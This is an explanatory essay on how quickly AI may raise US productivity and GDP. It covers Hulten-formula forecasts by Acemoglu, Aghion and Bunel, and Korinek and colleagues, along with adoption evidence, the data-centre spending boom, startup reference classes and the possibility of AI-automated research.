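Some delays come from outside the firm, and a better AI model alone does not remove them. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company has said it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule, which it announced in early 2021. On September 9, 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four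 years if things go well.

The part that AI sped up therefore took a year and a half, and testing will have taken at least eight and a half years. Much of that time depends on the disease. It destroys lung capacity gradually, so researchers have to wait to see whether patients on the drug decline more slowly than patients on a placebo. They also have to recruit enough people with a fairly rare condition.

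AI could still help a great deal with drug development. It may find suitable patients faster or reduce paperwork, but choosing better drugs to test could matter more. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although the first of them would arrive no sooner.

### What data centres and the stock market have added

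AI has already raised US GDP through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the boom in data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. He puts the effect at about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one that had no boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, which was above its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves only about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. Higher share prices add to this because shareholders feel richer and spend more.

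Shareholders' gains can raise output even if AI is not useful. If a shareholder spends some of the gains on restaurant meals, the restaurants serve more food and give their staff more hours. Output rises because people work more, and output per hour need not change. In Furman's simulation, unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower, so additional workers could account for around half of the 0.6% increase in output. A busy restaurant may also serve more meals per waiter, which raises measured productivity until customers stay at home.

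Spending can also end quickly, whereas a factory that has learned to arrange its machines better keeps the productivity gain in a recession. If the data centre boom stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

Furman left out any effect of AI on productivity. He believes there has been a small one, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". His estimates of the spending effect are also uncertain. In *What If?*, he warns that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because it relies on data from calm periods.

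The boom may slow the adoption of other technology. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and Furman argues that extra demand pushes up interest rates. In the factory example, an interest rate of 12% instead of 8% would raise the yearly cost of the electric factory from $110,000 to $130,000, giving the owner more reason to wait.

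### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity did

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s, expects AI to take decades to have an economic effect large enough to see in GDP growth or in the share of people who work. He argues this in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where the first "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology.

Hanson relies on the record of earlier technologies such as steam, electricity and personal computers, which all required firms to reorganise and invest in other things before productivity rose. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many people thought the old economic rules no longer applied, and the economists who disagreed were basically right. Hanson doesn't follow the technical details of current AI closely and thinks he doesn't need to. This is the weakest part of his argument, because how long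 adoption takes depends on what the technology can do.

Hanson quotes a reply from Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT. McAfee expects generative AI to spread faster because users can reach it over the internet and instruct it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that adding economic value takes a lot more than that.

Factories had to wait for power lines before they could use electricity, while most office workers already have everything they need to use AI. AI therefore avoids one of the main causes of delay in the spread of electricity, which helps explain how half of American adults came to use it within three years of ChatGPT's release. But AI has been just as available to firms, and three quarters of them still don't report using it, so lack of access can't be what is holding most of them back.

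A stronger reply is that AI can do some of the work of installing itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. AI can write the software that connects it to an insurer's payment system, draft the new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. One reader of Hanson's post accepted that AI might eventually do this, but thought it was a long way off.

In the experiment with 515 young companies, all had leading AI models and technical training, but those also shown how other firms had reorganised found 44% more uses for AI. The other companies either had not asked AI for more uses or had asked and not been given them all. Later models may be better at suggesting them.

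AI can also reduce the need for reorganisation by taking over longer pieces of work. The length of task that AI systems can complete on their own has been doubling about every seven months, according to figures from the research group METR cited in Faster, Please's *The pause before the gale*. In the insurance example, a model that handles only the documents speeds up 20% of the work and raises productivity by 22%. If a later model could do 80% of the work at the same speed, each claim would take 28% of its original time and productivity would be more than 3.5 times its original level, a gain that the first model could not match however fast it became.

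But somebody at the insurer would still have to let the model negotiate with garages and pay out money, and would have to accept the blame for its mistakes. Firms with fewer habits to change may do this first. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms used AI more. If established insurers hesitate for too long, a startup built around AI could take their customers, much as a new electric factory could undersell an old steam-powered one. The delay would then depend on how fast the startup could grow, and even Google took nine years to reach sales of 0.1% of GDP.

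## How this evidence changes forecasts of AI's economic effect

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the US economy range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 15% a year. Several use the same formula with different inputs, which depend heavily on how firms adopt new technology and very little on how often startups fail.

### The standard calculation

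In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to turn improvements in particular activities into a figure for the whole economy:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ activity's cost as a share of GDP × percentage fall in that cost

If bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%, because the economy can do the same bookkeeping and use the savings to produce something else. The total gain from several activities is the sum of their individual gains. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs, but becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

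Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used four inputs, which appear in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*:

- AI could do or help with tasks that account for 20% of GDP. This came from ratings of job tasks that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere published in 2023.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This came from a study of computer vision.
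- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, the average result of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of what the tasks cost, and the rest does not get cheaper.

AI therefore affects 20% × 23%, or 4.6%, of GDP and lowers costs there by 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At today's GDP, the gain would be worth about $215 billion a year by the tenth year, but the yearly increase would be too small to notice in the growth figures.

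Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for tasks that would be hard for AI to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that AI can learn transcription quickly because it is easy to check whether a transcript matches a recording. It is much harder to tell whether a doctor interpreted a cough correctly, and Acemoglu expects AI to do little better than imitate the average doctor when there is no clear measure of success.

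The 23% figure is probably the weakest of the four inputs. A firm that wanted computer vision usually had to pay for a system trained on pictures of its own products, which made sense only for large firms. A language model needs much less adaptation, and millions of users share the cost of training it. The calculation also covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

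Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. They assumed that exposed tasks make up 60% of GDP, that firms will use AI for half of them, that it saves 40% of labour costs, and that labour accounts for 57% of the total cost. Each of these inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together.

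### What newer evidence does to the inputs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to update the inputs to these forecasts. The paper is not independent of the industry, since the Anthropic Institute published it and part of its data comes from use of Anthropic's Claude, but it does describe its assumptions in unusual detail.

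By late 2025, people were using Claude substantially for tasks that made up about 14% of work in the US economy. This count gives half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 workers were using AI about 10% of the time they did such a task. That is lower than the share of firms using AI, because a firm that uses AI typically does so for few tasks and only some of the time. From trials and from experience at leading firms, they assume that AI lowers the cost of a task by roughly 26% to 36% when somebody does use it. With labour earning 60% of national income, the formula gives:

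0.6 × 14% × 10% × (26% to 36%) = about 0.2% to 0.3%

AI may have raised productivity by 0.2% to 0.3% between 2024 and mid-2026. That is small enough to explain why economists can't find it in national statistics and why nine in ten executives had noticed no effect. But it is already between a third and a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. His estimate now looks too low, unless AI saves much less in ordinary firms than it does in trials.

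The table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and changes one input at a time. The low values for the first two inputs are the recent measurements. The low value for savings comes from the customer-support experiment, since resolving 15% more problems an hour means spending 13% less time on each. The high values come from Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario for 2030.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Low value | Gain | High value | Gain |
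|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 14% | 0.47% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share of these for which firms use AI | 23% | 10% | 0.29% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 13% | 0.32% | 55% | 1.4% |
| All three together | | | 0.10% | | 8.8% |

The highest result is about 90 times the lowest, although no single input changes the gain by more than a factor of six. The inputs will probably move together, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can do more tasks, saves more time on each and is worth using more often.

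The formula is only a rough guide for the largest changes. Korinek and colleagues' full model gives a productivity gain of 13.4% for similar inputs, partly because it measures savings differently and uses a larger labour share. The low results are also too low to serve as ten-year forecasts, because they are based on AI's abilities and use staying at their 2025 and 2026 levels.

Some evidence suggests that savings could be far larger than any value in the table. An analysis of conversations with Claude implied that people worked about five times as fast on the tasks they gave it. Korinek and colleagues start from a much smaller gain, which seems sensible because people presumably give Claude the tasks it is best at, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spent checking the answer afterwards.

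### Forecasts from cautious to explosive

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. The table compares the scenarios with older forecasts, including those of Goldman Sachs, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and Korinek and Suh, which AI Frontiers summarises.

| Forecast | Date | Effect of AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
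| Acemoglu | 2024 | Productivity growth 0.07 points a year higher | Firms can profitably use AI for few tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2026 | GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 | AI does 4% of the economy's work |
| OECD | 2024 | Productivity growth about 0.5 points a year higher | Regulation, liability and habit slow adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Productivity growth 0.68 points a year higher | AI affects most of the economy |
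| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Productivity growth 1.5 points a year higher | Firms invest wherever AI pays |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2026 | GDP 8.3% higher by 2030 | AI does 12% of the economy's work |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2026 | GDP 32% higher by 2030 | AI does 30% of the work and more than doubles productivity there |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | GDP growth of up to 18% a year | AI keeps learning harder tasks |

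In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by 3.1%, but GDP rises by 8.3% because firms also invest more. Firms need computers to do the tasks that AI takes over from workers, so the country's stock of capital ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds roughly 5.5% to GDP.

The result therefore depends on how quickly investors will pay for more equipment. Korinek and colleagues admit that they assume faster investment than past saving rates would suggest. They defend this assumption because investors around the world finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build.

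The extreme scenario has GDP growing 15.4% a year by 2030. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a similar bet between two economists, on whether real US GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. A recovery from a deep recession would not count, because the rise is measured from the previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, so the person betting on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance is 20%. The same article says that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession.

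### What experts expected in 2026

Experts disagree much more about how AI's capabilities will affect the economy than about what those capabilities will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its moderate scenario for 2030, AI can do five-day programming tasks and partly run a research laboratory. In its rapid scenario, AI can run a company as well as a good chief executive can, and robots do nearly all industrial tasks.

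Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one a 14% chance, a total of 61%, which was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. Yet the median forecast in every group was for GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, according to the working paper on the survey, only half a percentage point above the usual official and private medium-run forecasts.

Economists expected so little growth from such capable AI because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population will slow growth anyway. The respondents who expected the most growth usually expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs.

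Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year. This seems low for a world where machines do almost all industrial work better than people, though it would make sense if most firms and governments were very slow to use them. The economists were also unsure, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%. The survey closed before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales.

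The public expects AI to have a larger economic effect than the economists do. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put the median answers into their model, which gave results close to the substantial scenario. But answers varied widely. About 30% of people thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time those tasks take.

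Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 expected growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Their most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending.

### Where startup failure rates belong

In Hulten's formula, the gain from a technology does not depend on who sells it. If a law firm saves 30% of the cost of reviewing contracts, the gain to the economy is the same whether the software comes from a startup or Microsoft. A startup's chance of success therefore matters to a forecast of national productivity only if nobody else would supply the product.

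The table shows which past cases are useful for which question.

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Will this newly funded AI company make money for its investors? | Startups at the same stage of funding |
| How many tasks can AI do? | AI's own recent progress |
| How much does it save on each? | Trials and firms' results |
| How soon will most firms use it well? | Electricity, computers and the internet |
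| Will AI speed up its own development? | No close precedent |

Forecasters use the wrong reference class, or group of past cases, if they multiply AI's total expected benefit by a startup's chance of success. They make a similar mistake if they assume that firms will adopt AI within two years because ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, since consumers, unlike firms, can adopt a product without reorganising anything.

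The historical record on general-purpose technologies is relevant but limited, and the few cases Hanson relies on can't give a precise estimate. AI Frontiers estimates that computers took 20 years to integrate into the economy. If AI takes as long, counting from ChatGPT's release, its full effect will come around 2042, or around 2032 if it takes half as long. Both dates are compatible with the history, because integration times have been getting shorter and nobody knows how much shorter they will get.

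### The same gain by two routes

Suppose someone invents software that lets firms producing 10% of GDP make the same output 5% more cheaply. If GDP stays at $32.5 trillion, the full gain is 0.5% of GDP, or about $160 billion a year. The software can reach customers through one startup or through the established companies that already sell them software. The numbers below are illustrative.

Assumptions if only one startup can supply it:

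- The startup has just raised its first round and has sales of $1 million. It has a 1% chance of becoming a large supplier, including the risk that the technology fails.
- Customers pay a fifth of what they gain, so the startup needs sales of about $32 billion, or 0.1% of GDP, to supply all of them.
- It gets there in nine years, the time Ford and Google took, and its sales grow at a constant rate.
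- Each customer needs three years to reorganise and gains nothing until then.

Assumptions if established suppliers can provide it:

- There is a 60% chance that the technology works and that they can copy or license it.
- They need two years to add it to products that 80% of the relevant firms already use.
- Those firms start using it at an even pace over the following five years.
- Each of them also needs three years to reorganise.

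| | One startup | Established suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 60% |
| Year when the gain reaches its maximum | 12 | 10 |
| Gain in year 10 if the route succeeds | 0.05% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |
| Expected gain in year 10 | $160 million | $78 billion |
| Expected gain in year 12 | $1.6 billion | $78 billion |

The expected gain from a route is the gain if it succeeds multiplied by its chance of success. In year 12, the expected gain is almost 50 times as large for established suppliers as for startups. Nearly all of that gap comes from the established suppliers' 60% chance of success, compared with 1% for startups, because a startup that succeeds is only two years slower.

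If 100 startups were working on the same software and each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and the startups' route would look about as good as the other route. The low success rate of startups is a serious problem for a forecast only when the forecast depends on one particular startup.

Slow adoption delays the gains from both established suppliers and the startup. If each customer needed nine years to reorganise instead of three, the established suppliers' gain would peak in year 16 and the startup's in year 18. Established suppliers could also wait until a startup threatens their existing products, as the replacement effect predicts. If they began only in year 5 and customers needed three years to reorganise, their gain would peak in year 15.

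General AI models now resemble the second route much more than the first. Several companies sell similar models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft distribute them to their existing business customers. If OpenAI failed, most of its customers could switch to a competitor within weeks. In the United States, driverless taxis are closer to the first route. So many companies have given up that a serious failure at Waymo could delay the industry by years. The first route also fits a startup with a patented drug that no other company may copy.

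AI companies could still all fail together. They depend on the same chips and many of the same investors, so if investors stopped paying for data centres, every supplier would have less computing to sell. A forecast of total adoption should include that risk, but the failure rate of ordinary startups is a poor measure of it.

### If AI automates research

The best argument for ignoring all these reference classes is that AI may automate research, including research on AI. Unlike electric motors, AI might be able to design better versions of itself. Its abilities could then improve far faster than those of any earlier technology, and the improved AI could speed up research in other fields.

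Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this one, which Korinek and colleagues use:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort / (stock of ideas)^2.86

The exponent reflects evidence that ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas is 1% larger, it takes about 2.9% more research to keep the stock growing at the same rate.

This makes the effect of a richer economy on research surprisingly small. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending are both 32% higher in 2030. If spending stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger than without AI. But that would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

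Korinek and colleagues call this result a likely lower bound because their model does not let new ideas improve AI. Any such improvement has to be part of the scenario's other assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, describes self-improving AI as the likely driver of the extreme scenario.

If new ideas also improve AI's ability to do research, the pace of growth depends on how much additional research each idea makes possible. Growth would keep accelerating if 1% more ideas improved AI researchers or lowered their cost enough to raise research effort by more than 2.9%. If effort rose by less, each round of improvement would be slower than the last, unless people added more researchers or computers. The 2.9% figure is for the economy as a whole, and the figure for AI research could be quite different.

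A small difference in the strength of the feedback can greatly change the outcome. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in the first year. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and any number of them would fit within five years. Ability would in theory become infinite, so in practice something else would start to limit it. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, there are only three in the first five years.

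Computing power is one likely limit, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. Other sciences also need physical experiments, and medical research needs patients. Mathematics has few such limits, which may be why AI has made the most progress there. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, as an example of AI speeding up research. However, even an important proof may not make anything cheaper to produce.

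The companies gave different accounts in 2026 of how much AI speeds up their research. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its AI agents could complete an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

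Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (2026).

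OpenAI's and Google's reports conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI measured success at tasks and Google measured overall progress. If all of a laboratory's research consisted of tasks like OpenAI's, and agents did 46% of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would be at most 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). Checking the agents' work and waiting for experiments to finish would reduce that speedup.

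Other data from OpenAI point to faster progress. The research group METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The calculation does not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research and how much from people or additional computing.

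Faster AI research would mainly raise the number of tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, which are two inputs in Hulten's formula. It would not automatically make firms use AI. With the high values from the earlier table, the gain is 8.8% if firms use AI for 60% of the tasks it can do, but 2.9% if they use it for 20%. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt forecasts that hold AI's abilities fixed, as Acemoglu's largely does, but a weaker reason to expect hospitals and insurers to change quickly, unless AI also takes over the work of reorganising them or new firms built around AI replace them.

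### Signs that would favour a faster or slower forecast

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios differ little before 2028, so national output will not tell them apart soon. By 2030 the differences should be obvious.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
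| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

A single good quarter is weak evidence for any forecast of AI's economic effect. *Upward Revision in GDP* (Chinn, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but that a running estimate for the fourth quarter was 2.9%.

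Adoption should give earlier signs. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads from technology and finance into heavily regulated industries such as health care. By that test, the evidence has shifted towards faster forecasts, because by October 2026 health care firms were slightly more likely than average to use AI. But that count includes firms that hardly use it. The evidence would be much stronger if most firms that use AI came to rely on it in more than three parts of their business, or if AI began to do work that currently needs a professional's approval.

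Wages could show which tasks AI is taking over. If pay falls for copywriters but not for nurses, teachers or managers, that would support Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks. In the extreme scenario, office and professional workers as a group earn 11.5% less in 2030 than they would without AI, and everyone else earns 34% more.

For research, the most informative sign would be output that rises with computing power even when the number of researchers does not. AI Frontiers also proposes tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from project start to patent filing, and success rates in drug trials. In AI research, a rapid fall in Google's 88% figure would support a faster forecast, especially if its capability index also rose faster without a matching increase in computing. If the figure fell but progress stayed steady, something other than human labour would probably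 be the limit.

Spending on data centres is a poor sign of productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The largest cloud companies plan to raise spending $500 billion above 2026 levels, which will increase measured investment whether or not their customers benefit.

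A fall in data-centre investment could be more informative. If that investment collapsed and output per hour kept rising quickly in the industries that use AI most, it would be good evidence that their gains did not depend on the investment boom. If productivity growth instead fell back to its old rate and stayed there after the economy recovered, forecasts that AI will affect the economy slowly would look much more plausible.
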